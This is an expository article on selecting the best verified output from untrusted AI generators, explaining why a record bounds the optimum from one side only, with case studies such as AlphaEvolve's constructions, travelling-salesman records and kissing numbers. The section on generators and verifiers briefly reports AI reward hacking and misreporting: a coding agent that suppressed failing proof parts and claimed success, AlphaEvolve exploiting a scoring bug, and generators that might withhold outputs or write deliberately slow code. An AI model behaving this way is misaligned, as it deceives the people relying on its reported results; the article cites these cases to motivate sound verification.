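# What choosing the best of many verified AI outputs shows about optimality

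## Generators, verifiers and the best verified output

Best-of-many selection gets reliable results from AI systems without requiring anyone to trust them. One or more models generate many candidate answers to the same problem, such as proofs of a theorem, programs or arrangements of spheres. A separate, trusted program checks each candidate, scores the valid ones and selects the one with the best score. This shows that the selected answer is valid and that no other candidate scored better. It does not show that no better answer exists, even when the selected answer breaks a decades-old record.

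### Generators

A generator is anything that proposes candidate outputs, such as a language model, a search program or a person. Many systems combine a language model with a search program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a well-known example, in which Google's Gemini models write computer programs, automated evaluators run and score them, and the models use the higher-scoring programs to write the next round. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran the system on 67 mathematical problems. When they only wanted a good object, however it was found, they had the models write search programs instead of the object itself. Each search program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it could, so one slow call to a language model could set off a search through millions of candidates.

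A generator is untrusted when its users do not rely on its competence or its good faith. Even a very strong model can be untrusted, and probably should be. According to *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026), model output can fail because the model misreads the task or hallucinates, or because it subverts the task on purpose, a possibility that safety arguments rule out less and less often. Bad faith can also be milder, with no larger plan behind it. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) points out that an agent rewarded for passing a check has an incentive to look for flaws in the check. It cites an industrial report of a coding agent that used an assumption to suppress the failing parts of a proof and then reported success.

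### Verifiers

A verifier is the trusted checker that confirms an output is valid and computes its score, the number used to rank valid outputs. A higher score is better, unless it measures something to be minimized, such as running time.

Untrusted generators are usable because checking an output is often far easier than finding it. *NeuralCert* (2026), which deals with computer-found mathematical constructions, gives a clear example. Producing a competitive candidate takes a full optimisation pipeline, but confirming the inequality that follows from it takes a few seconds on ordinary hardware. A reader who distrusts every stage of the search can run only that check, because the claim doesn't depend on how the candidate was found.

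The method of checking depends on the kind of output. For proofs, the usual tool is a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language in which people or models write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a machine to check. A fairly small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of the logic. The kernel examines only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician wrote it or a model produced it by random sampling.

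The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code written to deceive, and recommends a stricter procedure for them. The user writes a "challenge" file containing the theorem but no proof, and the generator submits a solution file. A tool called comparator then checks that the theorem statements in the two files match exactly, including every definition they use, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and, in its strictest mode, that several independently written kernels all accept it. A human still has to check that the theorem in the challenge file means what it is supposed to mean.

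A construction is an explicit mathematical object with some wanted property. The kissing problem, for example, asks how many unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. A candidate answer is a list of sphere centres, and a checker measures the distance between every two of them to confirm that none is below 2. Computers normally store numbers to limited precision, however, so two spheres that seem to touch may overlap slightly. Georgiev and colleagues reduced the total overlap to around 10⁻²⁰, small enough for a simple mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. On a different problem, they compared a fast checker that used ordinary rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. A checker of constructions is trustworthy when it uses exact arithmetic like this, or interval arithmetic, which tracks a guaranteed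 range for each number.

Programs need two checks, the first of which is for correctness. *AlgoVeri* (2026) describes a verified program as code, a specification of what the code should do, and a proof that the code meets that specification. Unlike a unit test, which covers one input at a time, the specification covers every valid input.

But a correct program can still be very slow. *Djinnlang* is an unusually strict language in which the programmer writes only the specification, and the model must prove that any two programs meeting it would give the same outputs. The model then has no freedom over what the program computes, but it can still decide how fast the program runs. Henniger and colleagues worry about code that is deliberately slow on certain inputs. *Maestro* (2026), a system in which AI agents write programs together with proofs, has a separate reviewing step partly because a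 proof would not catch a correct algorithm with the wrong running time.

So the second check is to count the operations the algorithm uses. Sometimes this is easy. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications of individual numbers, which anyone can count in the written-out algorithm. When an algorithm has loops, the number of operations depends on the input, and someone has to prove a bound on it. *CrossCheck I* (2026) does this for ordinary imperative programs, using a bound checker that is itself verified in Lean.

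The argument about optimality assumes a sound verifier, one that accepts only valid outputs and scores them correctly. Real verifiers are not always sound. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five automated solvers. In one early experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, AlphaEvolve kept finding strange functions that exploited the numerical integration in the scoring code and got impossibly high scores. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that if a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, success levels off at the verifier's precision however many samples one draws. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) stresses that most tasks have no sound verifier at all. These serious problems concern whether the winner is valid. Whether it is the best possible is a separate question, which remains even when the verifier is perfect.

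### Sampling and selection

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can fail on a problem and then solve it on the next try. Repeated sampling takes advantage of this. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, measured the effect on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, solved 67.0% of the tasks in one attempt. When it made eight independent attempts at each task, at least one was correct for 79.0% of the tasks.

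A selection method can fail to pick a correct answer even when one is among the attempts. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' method, which had no access to the hidden tests that decide correctness, picked a correct answer on 76.4% of tasks. A sound verifier that also accepts every correct answer would have reached 79.0%. That is the most any selection method could achieve with those eight attempts, because none of them was correct on the remaining tasks.

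On these tasks a patch either works or it doesn't. Best-of-many selection adds a score:

1. Fix the problem, the test for validity and the score.
2. Collect candidates from as many samples or generators as the budget allows.
3. Run the verifier on each candidate and throw away the invalid ones.
4. Keep the valid candidate with the best score.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *ProofOptimizer*, apply this recipe to the shortening of Lean proofs. The score is a cost, the length of the proof in tokens (the small units into which a program splits text). Start with a proof of length $|p|$ and sample $k$ attempts at a shorter one. If attempt $i$ passes Lean and is shorter than the original, let $l_i$ be its length; otherwise let $l_i = |p|$. The result is

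$$\min(l_1, l_2, \ldots, l_k).$$

A broken attempt therefore wastes only computing time. Gu and colleagues repeated the process, starting each round from the shortest proof so far. They ran six rounds with 64 samples per proof and then two more with 1,024. Average length fell from 334 tokens to 75 on one standard set of problems and from 1,468 to 811 on a harder one. The last two rounds still brought significant improvement, so the proofs selected after round six, though valid and the shortest found up to then, were on average considerably longer than necessary.

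The original proofs had so much to cut because the models that wrote them had been trained on a reward for correctness alone. One of the AI proofs that Gu and colleagues worked on, for a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, ran to 4,357 lines. Newer work shows the same pattern. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) examined 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written Lean mathematics and measured how much they saved by proving a repeated piece once and reusing it. They achieved 31% of the possible saving, compared with 73% in mathlib, Lean's main, largely human-written library. Heavier use of automation explains part of that difference, but among proofs that use no automation, the figures were still 55% for the AI projects and 86% for mathlib.

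Optimality matters with an untrusted generator because a valid output may still be wasteful or second-rate. A validity check cannot detect this because it accepts any correct proof, even one that is needlessly long.

### Relative and absolute optimality

Write $V$ for the set of all valid outputs, including those that nobody has ever written down, and $F$ for the outputs that the generators actually found and the verifier accepted. Let $s(x)$ be the score of output $x$, with higher better, and let $w$ be the winner. Two claims about $w$ sound alike:

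- Relative optimality: $s(w) \ge s(x)$ for every $x$ in $F$.
- Absolute optimality: $s(w) \ge s(x)$ for every $x$ in $V$.

Relative optimality is easy to establish because $F$ is a finite list, so comparing its scores is enough. $V$ is usually enormous and often infinite. *Reachable Global Optimization in AI Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction between "best visited" and "exact global". It describes a list of evaluated candidates with their scores as the weakest and most common kind of evidence, which is often good enough for comparing engineering options but cannot support a global claim.

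A record is the best verified score known at a given date. It is a case of relative optimality in which $F$ includes everything anyone has found by that date. The date matters because $F$ keeps growing while $V$ stays fixed.

### Bounds from one side

Suppose someone wants the shortest round trip through a list of towns. The shortest possible trip can be no longer than any route they find, whatever method they used to find it. The length of that route is therefore an upper bound on the minimum, but it doesn't show how much shorter a trip could be.

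The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page tracks records for a version of this puzzle, known as the travelling salesman problem (TSP), with 1,904,711 places around the world. Yuichi Nagata holds the record with a tour of 7,515,755,912 metres (about 7.5 million kilometres), found in October 2025. It is 44 metres shorter than the previous record, from February 2021. Anyone with the data can add up the legs and confirm the length, so the shortest tour is certainly no longer than this. The earlier record tours also gave correct upper bounds, but they were not the shortest. The page lists twelve records since the one that stood in June 2003, and together they cut about 2,670 kilometres from the tour.

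To know how much shorter a tour could be, one needs a lower bound, which is a length that no route can get below. Finding a route doesn't establish a lower bound, because the bound must hold for every route, including those nobody has tried. In 2007, a program called Concorde established a lower bound of 7,512,218,268 metres for the world tour. Nagata's tour is about 3,538 kilometres longer than this bound, so it is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible tour. It may be optimal, but nobody knows.

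Sometimes the two numbers meet. In the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances*, last updated in July 2022, the best tour through 24,978 places in Sweden and the lower bound are both 855,597, which settles the matter. For 71,009 places in China the tour stood at 4,566,506 and the bound at 4,565,452. (How anyone proves a lower bound is a subject of its own, the subject of certificates of optimality.)

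When the aim is to maximise, a valid arrangement of spheres gives a lower bound instead, because the maximum must be at least that large. Proving the arrangement optimal requires a matching upper bound. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that can touch a central one in eleven-dimensional space, one more than the previous record. The best upper bound that Georgiev and colleagues list is 868. In four dimensions both bounds are 24, so the problem is solved. Georgiev and colleagues had no comparable way to get strong upper bounds from AlphaEvolve, because it is a tool for finding good examples rather than proving something about all possible examples.

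A generator can itself mistake the best output it has found for the best possible one. In an experiment from *Algebraic World Model* (2026), the OpenAI model GPT-6 Astra had to find the lowest-cost way to win a game. It found a winning route with a cost of 22, assumed without proof that this was the minimum, and so ruled out wins at 19, 20 and 21. The system under study found a winning route with a cost of 19 and proved, within its learned model of the game, that no route with a lower cost would win.

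## Why the best output found bounds the optimum from one side only

Finding more winning routes at a cost of 22 or above would not have justified GPT-6 Astra's assumption that 22 was the minimum, unless the model had gone through every route in the game. The same is true of best-of-many selection in general, and the argument needs only three premises:

1. The verifier is sound, so the winner $w$ is valid and really has the score $s(w)$.
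2. The log of the search, meaning every candidate so far with its score, is finite and leaves out some possible outputs.
3. Whoever judges the winner has only the log to go on.

The true optimum, $s^*$, is the best score of any valid output. The first premise gives the lower bound $s^* \ge s(w)$. The other two premises give no upper bound on $s^*$.

### The two-world argument

Suppose a model proposes a thousand constructions, and the best one that passes the verifier scores 96. Possibly no valid output scores higher, or possibly one scores 120 and the model never proposed it. The log would be the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only the log cannot certify the winner as optimal in the first case without also wrongly certifying it in the second.

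A cleverer search doesn't help. A search that learns from its earlier scores gets the same feedback in both worlds, so with the same random choices it proposes the same candidates. A randomized rule certifies the winner as optimal equally often in both worlds. If the model draws a million samples instead of a thousand, there is another World B whose extra output is one those samples missed.

Tavory and Cohen (2026), in *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates*, prove a version of this for problems such as tuning the settings of a machine-learning system, where the score can vary continuously. Let $f_0$ be a function that gives the score of each setting, and let $w$ be the best setting sampled. Choose a small region without any samples, and a point $z$ inside it. Now add a continuous bump $b$ that is zero outside the region and, at $z$, satisfies

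$$b(z) > f_0(w) - f_0(z) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error one is willing to tolerate. The new function $f_1 = f_0 + b$ agrees with the old one at every sample, but $z$ now beats $w$ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $w$ scores 96, $z$ scores 80 and the tolerance is 1, any bump higher than 17 will do. A bump of 40 brings $z$ up to 120.

*Global Continuous Optimization with Error Bound and Fast Convergence* (2016) traces this idea to a 1978 work by Dixon, and describes the problem as a solution that may sit on an arbitrarily high and narrow peak. Solis and Wets (1981), in *Minimization by Random Search Techniques*, report Dixon's observation that the problem remains even when the function is twice continuously differentiable, because there is always some unsampled region where one can smoothly redraw the function so that the region contains the global minimum. Lakshmanan (2024),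 in *Uncomputability of Global Optima for Nonconvex Functions in the Oracle Model*, argues that even with unlimited computing time, an algorithm that can only evaluate a function at chosen points lacks the information to decide whether a given point is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum.

World B is often mathematically impossible. The kissing number in four dimensions is 24, so no world contains an arrangement with 25 spheres. But an arrangement of 24 looked the same before anyone had proved this, and ruling out 25 took a proof about all arrangements. Sometimes World B is the real one. As far as anyone knew, the 2021 record for the world tour might have been the shortest possible, until Nagata found a shorter tour.

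The argument shows only that we can't tell from the log whether a better output exists. It doesn't show that one is likely to exist, and 96 may well be the optimum.

### The sampling gap and the blind-spot gap

When a generator samples at random, World B's extra output has to be one the generator rarely produces. If each sample has probability $p$ of being that output, $n$ samples include it with probability at most $np$. So the outputs a search is likely to miss depend on the generator.

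The reachable set is the set of outputs that a generator has a non-negligible probability of producing within the available budget. A threshold, such as a 1% chance of appearing at least once, makes this exact. With a budget of a million independent samples, an output then needs a probability of at least about one in a hundred million per sample. Any output actually found also counts as reachable, even if its probability is below the threshold.

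Now suppose that the best output found scores 96, the best reachable output scores 98, and the true optimum is 120. The winner is 24 points short of the optimum, and this distance has two parts:

$$\underbrace{120 - 96}_{\text{total: } 24} \;=\; \underbrace{98 - 96}_{\text{sampling gap: } 2} \;+\; \underbrace{120 - 98}_{\text{blind-spot gap: } 22}$$

The sampling gap is the difference between the best score found and the best score in the reachable set. Better luck or fuller use of the same budget can close it. The blind-spot gap is the difference between the best reachable score and the true optimum, and closing it requires a different generator or a vastly larger budget. A stricter threshold for what counts as reachable moves points from the sampling gap to the blind-spot gap, but the two gaps still add up to 24 points.

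Agarwal, Angell and colleagues (2026), in *BOReFT*, divide the distance in nearly the same way. Their system searches for hidden words and for molecules by adjusting the internal activations of a language model whose weights stay fixed. They separate a "search gap", which better searching can reduce, from a "representational gap", which the model and its training determine and which no further search can reduce. (Their gaps compare average scores, not best ones.)

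Agarwal and colleagues also prove that a generator can reliably reproduce every known target and still be unable to reliably produce any unknown one. Their proof constructs an artificial generator that does this, from a broader class than real language models, so it doesn't show that real models are this bad. But it does show that, without further assumptions, we can't infer from a generator's success on known outputs that it can reach unknown ones.

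Older search methods can also be unable to find the optimum. Masuyama, Dan and Umetani (2022), in *Curse of Scale-Freeness*, study methods that start from a random solution, improve it step by step until no small change helps, and then start again. If no starting point leads such a method to the global optimum, its scores may have a finite upper limit that differs from the true optimum. In the example, that limit would be 98. The best score found would rise from 96 towards 98 and level off, much as it would if 98 were the optimum.

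The sampling gap can also close very slowly. Masuyama and colleagues find that the number of extra trials needed to halve it eventually grows in proportion to the number already run. If halving the gap took a thousand extra trials after the first thousand, it would take about a million more after a million trials.

A generator that is better on average can leave more questions unsolved, even after many attempts at each. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that pass an automatic check. For one small model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, they drew between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per question, depending on the test. The trained model solved 48 questions that the original model never solved, but it failed on 175 that the original solved at least once. Neither model solved 793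 of the 3,404 questions.

Some of those changes must be luck, since a model that answers a question correctly once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one test and miss it in the next. But the pattern also appears on single tasks. On a leg-counting puzzle, a ProRL model answered 28% of questions correctly on the first attempt, against 4% for the original model. After 1,024 attempts per question, the original had solved 40% and the ProRL model 30%.

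Someone with only the log can see the best score found, 96, but not the 98 this generator can reach or the optimum of 120. Extreme value theory can sometimes estimate the 98 from the pattern of high scores, but not the 120. An untrusted generator may also withhold its best output, and verifying the outputs it does provide can't detect this.

### Small spaces and known ceilings

The argument assumes that at least one possible output is missing from the log. If the log contains every possible output, there is no World B, and the best output found is the optimum. Benning (2025) notes in *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* that, without assumptions about the function, the only way to be sure of the optimum is to try every input, which is impossible when there are infinitely many.

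Checking every candidate can work for small problems. There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits, and a verifier that checks a million candidates a second can check them all in about a second. For strings of 100 binary digits, it would need about 40 quadrillion years. The proofs that Gu and colleagues shortened to an average of 75 tokens are far too long for this method. If a model can choose among 100,000 tokens at each position, there are $10^{370}$ strings of 74 tokens, and showing by brute force that no shorter proof exists would mean checking all of those and every shorter string.

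Random sampling is a poor way to cover even a small space. If all 1,048,576 strings are equally likely, seeing each one at least once takes about 15 million draws on average, because most of the later draws are repeats. To tell that the list is complete, someone also has to know how many strings there are, and that number comes from the definition of the problem.

A known maximum score can also prove that an output is optimal. Agarwal and colleagues tested their system on Semantle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word and is scored on how close each guess is in meaning. The score is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers that represent the words. A standard inequality shows that this can never exceed 1, so no guess can beat one that scores 1.

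A ceiling isn't much use unless it is close to the best score found. If the score in the running example can't exceed 150, that ceiling shows only that the winner, at 96, is at most 54 points below the optimum. The proved ceiling for the kissing problem in eleven dimensions is also far above the best arrangement found. In all these cases, the samples give the lower bound, and the upper bound has to come from the scoring rule or a theorem.

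### The full-support objection

Another objection is that language models seem to have no blind spot. At each step, a model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, none of which is exactly zero. As *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out, every string of tokens therefore has some probability, including strange spellings that nobody would write. This property is called full support. If the optimal output fits within the length limit and the sampling settings don't cut off unlikely tokens, a model that samples forever will produce it with probability 1.

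Solis and Wets proved a general theorem of this kind for random search. If a search eventually samples every region of positive volume, the probability that its best value is within any given distance of the optimum approaches 1 as the number of steps grows. They had to exclude optima at isolated points. In their example, the function is $x^2$ except that its value at $x = 1$ is changed to $-10$, and a search finds that minimum only if it tests exactly $x = 1$.

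The theorem is correct, but it applies to a search without a time limit. Suppose the optimal output has a probability of $10^{-30}$. This is less exotic than it sounds, since an output of 100 tokens, each with a 50% chance at its step, has about that probability. The chance that $n$ independent samples include it at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-30})^n.$$

If each independent sample has a $10^{-30}$ chance of producing a particular output, the chance of having seen that output at least once is about $10^{-18}$ after a trillion samples, 63% after $10^{30}$, and 95% after about $3 \times 10^{30}$. At a billion samples a second, $10^{30}$ samples take about 32 trillion years, more than two thousand times the age of the universe.

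Coordinating the samples so that they overlap less hardly changes this. *QuasiMoTTo* (2026) studies such coordination and derives a limit for every sampling scheme in which each sample keeps the model's own probabilities. The chance that $k$ samples include an output of probability $p$ is at most $kp$. Even the best possible scheme therefore needs $10^{30}$ samples to be certain of including an output with probability $10^{-30}$, while the same number of independent samples already has a 63% chance of including it.

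The real situation can be better than this for two reasons. First, many different outputs may be equally good, such as the same proof with different variable names, and then their probabilities add up. Wu and colleagues therefore sum the probabilities of all correct answers to a question, and call the question accessible only if the total exceeds a chosen threshold. Second, the probabilities can change during a search. AlphaEvolve feeds its better programs back to the model, and a program that was very unlikely at the start may be quite likely as a small improvement on one of those. Searches like this can find outputs that repeated sampling from a fixed model would be very unlikely to produce.

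Neither provides a rule for when to stop. When the generator produces the output that scores 120, the log shows a new best score, just as it did at 96 and 98, and nothing marks it as the last. For any given problem, some number of samples would very probably be enough to find the optimal output, but that number depends on the generator's probability of producing it, which nobody knows.

If one did know a minimum for that probability, a stopping rule would be easy. Törn, in *Global Optimization*, explains that a search must place at least one sample in the region from which the global minimum can be reached, and that without some information about the region's size there is no hope of a proper stopping condition. He then assumes a size. If a random sample lands in the region with probability at least $p$, then $k$ samples hit it with probability at least

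$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and a 95% chance of success, Törn gets 2,995 samples. But if the true probability is $10^{-30}$, the same 2,995 samples have a chance of about $3 \times 10^{-27}$, and their scores could look exactly the same. The 0.001 was an assumption, and the samples did nothing to support it. Solis and Wets derive the same kind of rule, remark that one seldom knows such a minimum when random search is needed, and conclude that the search for a good stopping criterion "seems doomed to fail". (Repeated failure to improve does support some weaker probability statements, mostly about what the same generator will do next.)

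### Known structure

Most real problems have structure, and people who work on them know some of it. In *My Views on Some Global Optimization Methods*, Neumaier says that methods with built-in guarantees need more or less detailed global information about the problem, and that methods using only function values "can never be sure of not having missed the global optimizer".

The simplest example of such information is a limit on how fast the score can change, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a machine has one dial that runs from 0 to 1, and its score can change by at most 100 points per unit of turn. Moving the dial by 0.01 then changes the score by at most 1 point. Fifty evenly spaced samples can put every position within 0.01 of a sample, so if the best of them scores 96, no position scores more than 97. Two-world reasoning fails here because a hidden peak of 120 would be steeper than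 the limit allows.

The number of samples needed grows quickly with the number of dials. With ten dials, and the same limit applied to whichever dial moves furthest, the grid needs $50^{10}$ samples, or about $10^{17}$. Benning shows that no method can do substantially better on every function that obeys the limit. A method that uses at least two fewer samples than the smallest adequate grid leaves a spot far from all its samples. A bump of the permitted steepness could sit there undetected and be high enough to break the guarantee. For the single dial, even the best method therefore needs at least 49 samples.

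The limit also has to come from somewhere other than the samples, because World B can contain a steeper change than any seen so far. Tavory and Cohen tested a similar way of estimating from samples, using more sophisticated assumptions about smoothness, in 512 searches on artificial functions with known optima. When they fitted the assumptions to the data and then treated them as if they had been fixed in advance, 18.3% of runs wrongly declared the best setting found to be near-optimal, and 26.7% did so correctly. Their own method starts with a list of possible assumptions, drops those that the data contradict, and uses the most cautious of the rest. It made a wrong declaration in 9.1% of runs and a correct one in 28.0%. Its guarantee holds only if at least one assumption on the original list is true.

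Smoothness rarely holds for proofs and programs, because changing one token can turn a valid proof into an invalid one. A theorem about every valid output can still rule out World B for them. Such a theorem follows from the definition of the problem, and someone could prove it without drawing any samples.

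## AI-found constructions that were soon improved

When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025, it reported that the system had matched the best known answer on roughly 75% of more than 50 open mathematical problems and improved on it in 20%. The improved answers were valid records, and nobody could rule out that some were optimal. Several turned out not to be, including one that was improved on eight days later by a single person using a better idea and a free arithmetic library.

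Some people who beat an AI-found record did so by refining the AI's construction. The gains were usually small, which suggests that the search had stopped just short of a local optimum. Others used a different idea and sometimes gained a lot, which is better evidence that the search tends to miss some kinds of construction.

### Sums and differences of sets

The set {0, 1, 3} has six different sums of two members, with repeats allowed (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6), and seven differences, from −3 to 3. Differences tend to outnumber sums because 1 + 3 equals 3 + 1, but 1 − 3 doesn't equal 3 − 1. The problem is to find how far differences can outnumber sums for a finite set of whole numbers.

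More exactly, mathematicians want the largest exponent $\theta$ for which there are arbitrarily large sets $A$ and $B$ with

$$|A+B| \le K|A| \quad\text{and}\quad |A-B| \ge c(K)\,|A+B|^{\theta}.$$

The bars count members, $K$ is a fixed number, and $c(K)$ is a positive constant. In 2007 Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa showed that any single set $U$ of non-negative integers that contains zero gives a lower bound:

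$$\theta \ge 1 + \frac{\log\left(|U-U|/|U+U|\right)}{\log(2\max(U)+1)}.$$

So $U$ scores well if it has many more differences than sums and its largest member is small. The set {0, 1, 3} scores 1.079. The best score in 2007 was 1.14465, and AlphaEvolve raised the record to 1.1584 with a set of 54,265 integers.

Eight days after the announcement, Gerbicz (2025), in *Sums and differences of sets (improvement over AlphaEvolve)*, reached 1.173050, a slightly larger improvement than AlphaEvolve's. He started from the 2007 construction and did not use AlphaEvolve's set. That construction takes every list of $m$ non-negative numbers whose total is at most $L$ and reads each list as the digits of one integer. To keep different sums from colliding, the base has to be more than twice the largest possible digit. A single digit could be as large as $L$, so the base was about $2L$ and the integers were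 enormous, which worsens the formula's result.

Gerbicz noticed that the average digit is at most $L/m$, so most of the room for digits up to $L$ goes unused. He threw out every list with a digit above a small cap $B$, which let him use base $2B+1$. In his final construction, $L$ is 65,536 and $B$ is 5, so the base drops from about 131,000 to 11. The cap removes many lists, but it shrinks the integers by far more.

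He also derived formulas for the number of sums and differences, so he could score a set without listing its members. A search of small cases took less than a second on one processor core and found a set with more than $10^{40}$ members that scored 1.162997, already higher than AlphaEvolve's score. The final set has more than $10^{43546}$ members, and confirming its score in exact arithmetic took about 15 hours. Both sets are too large for a program that has to list a set's members before scoring it.

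Gerbicz correctly expected that a larger $L$ would add less than 0.0001. *Sums and differences of sets* (Zheng, June 2025) calculates that the scores approach 1.173077 as $m$ and $L$ grow without limit. Zheng compared caps from 3 to 10 and found that 5 was the best. This family of sets seems unable to score much above 1.173077, but other sets may do better. Gerbicz quotes an upper bound of 4/3.

A related problem went much worse for the searches. Here the aim is to have many sums and few differences, and the score of a set $A$ is

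$$C(A) = \frac{\log\left(|A+A|/|A|\right)}{\log\left(|A-A|/|A|\right)}.$$

AlphaEvolve reached 1.1219 in November 2025, starting from a 1973 baseline of 1.0598. Lin and Li (2026) point out in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets* that this was never a record, because Penman and Wells had already reached 1.1259 in 2013. Lin and Li list eight published results from AI searches on the problem, ranging from 1.0786 to 1.1449. The systems that produced them were built on models from several companies.

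A classical inequality shows that the score can't exceed 2, and in July 2026 Lin and Li proved that sets can score arbitrarily close to 2. They found their construction with an AI research agent, Hyra, so AI's ability wasn't what had kept earlier scores lower. Their early runs reached about 1.21 by scoring sets that a program had listed in full, which limited the sets' size. They then let the agents propose constructions and arguments in ordinary language, and used another model's judgments to guide the search. Hyra produced the construction behind the proof after about 24 hours. In the resulting family of sets, the first one that their theorem guarantees will beat all the earlier searches has about $10^{190}$ members.

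### Multiplying small matrices

The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, takes 49. In October 2022 AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system built only for this kind of problem, found methods that take 47 for 4×4 matrices and 96 for 5×5 matrices, where the record had been 98. Both methods work only in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0.

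Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer reduced the 5×5 count to 95 multiplications. They rewrote AlphaTensor's algorithm in small steps until they could remove a multiplication. They then developed this into a general search method based on what they called a flip graph, in which each point is a correct algorithm and each edge is a rewrite that keeps it correct.

An algorithm of this type is a sum of terms $a \otimes b \otimes c$, one for each multiplication. The factor $a$ lists which entries of the first matrix to combine, $b$ does the same for the second matrix, and $c$ gives the places in the answer where the product goes. When two terms share a factor, a flip replaces them with two others:

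$$a \otimes b \otimes c + a \otimes b' \otimes c' \;=\; a \otimes (b+b') \otimes c + a \otimes b' \otimes (c'-c).$$

Each side has two terms, so a single flip saves no multiplications. But if a long random walk of flips makes $c'$ equal to $c$, the last term is zero and the algorithm needs one fewer multiplication. The method uses no language model, and it can start from any existing algorithm, including one found by an AI.

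AlphaEvolve worked on more matrix sizes, and in ordinary number systems. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it matched the best known count for 38 of 54 sizes, improved it for 14, and fell short for the other two. Its most famous result is a method for multiplying 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) objected that the method multiplies complex numbers even when both matrices are real. A complex multiplication takes three real ones, so by his reckoning the method needs between 50 and 144 real multiplications, while Strassen's needs 49.

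Later in June 2025, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic answered that objection by transforming AlphaEvolve's algorithm into an equivalent one that uses only rational numbers and still takes 48 multiplications. The new version works in any number system in which one can divide by 2.

### Packing circles in a square

AlphaEvolve also set a record for packing 26 circles of any sizes into a unit square, without overlaps, to maximize the sum of their radii. *The FM Agent* (2025) gives the previous best sum as 2.634 and AlphaEvolve's as 2.63586.

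One can write this problem down completely in a few lines. If circle $i$ has radius $r_i$ and its centre is the point $p_i = (x_i, y_i)$, the task is to make the sum of the radii as large as possible while keeping

$$r_i \le \min(x_i,\; 1-x_i,\; y_i,\; 1-y_i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert \ge r_i + r_j.$$

The first condition keeps each circle inside the square, and the second keeps the distance between any two centres at least equal to the sum of the two circles' radii.

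Packing 26 circles involves 78 unknowns and 325 pairs of circles that must not overlap. General-purpose optimisation solvers take problems in this form. The software company FICO tried its solver, Xpress, on some of AlphaEvolve's showcase problems. Zuse Institute Berlin reports that within weeks Xpress beat AlphaEvolve on circle packing and on a problem about spreading points to minimise the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest.

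Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*. They ran Xpress and the open-source solver SCIP, both unmodified, on plain formulations of several AlphaEvolve problems. Both solvers reproduced the earlier best solutions and improved several of them. *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (2026) extends the approach to more packing problems.

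This method differed from AlphaEvolve's, but it can't have gained much on 26 circles because there was little to gain. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the best total as of May 2026 as 2.635983 and credits it to AlphaEvolve, which had evidently improved on its first answer. The FM Agent, another system that evolves programs, reached 2.63597, and *GigaEvo* (2025) reports a rounded total of 2.636. All of these totals are within about 0.0001 of the original record.

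Records seem easier to beat when there are more circles. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a small open-source system that found ten new best solutions for between 101 and 114 circles, at a cost of $28. The Packomania database, which tracks these records, accepted all ten.

### Touching spheres in eleven dimensions

The record for the kissing problem in eleven dimensions stood at 582 spheres for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral researcher at Aalto University, raised it to 592, and AlphaEvolve then found 593. According to HIIT's *Researcher cracks new ‘kissing number’ bounds*, Ganzhinov also set records of 510 in ten dimensions and 1,932 in fourteen, which AlphaEvolve didn't beat.

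The arrangement of 593 spheres remained the best known for about eleven months. In March 2026 Bianchi and colleagues opened EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents belonging to different people submit answers to open problems, download each other's best submissions and discuss them. Together AI, the company behind the site, reports that agents had found an arrangement of 604 spheres by 11 April.

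The agents reached that result in stages. The first problem on the site was to arrange 594 spheres, and each submission was scored by its total overlap, so a valid arrangement would score zero. For a long time, several agents made small improvements to one arrangement with an overlap of about 0.156. Then an agent submitted a very different arrangement with an overlap of 0.0119. Someone who had seen only the earlier scores level off could easily have concluded that 594 spheres don't fit.

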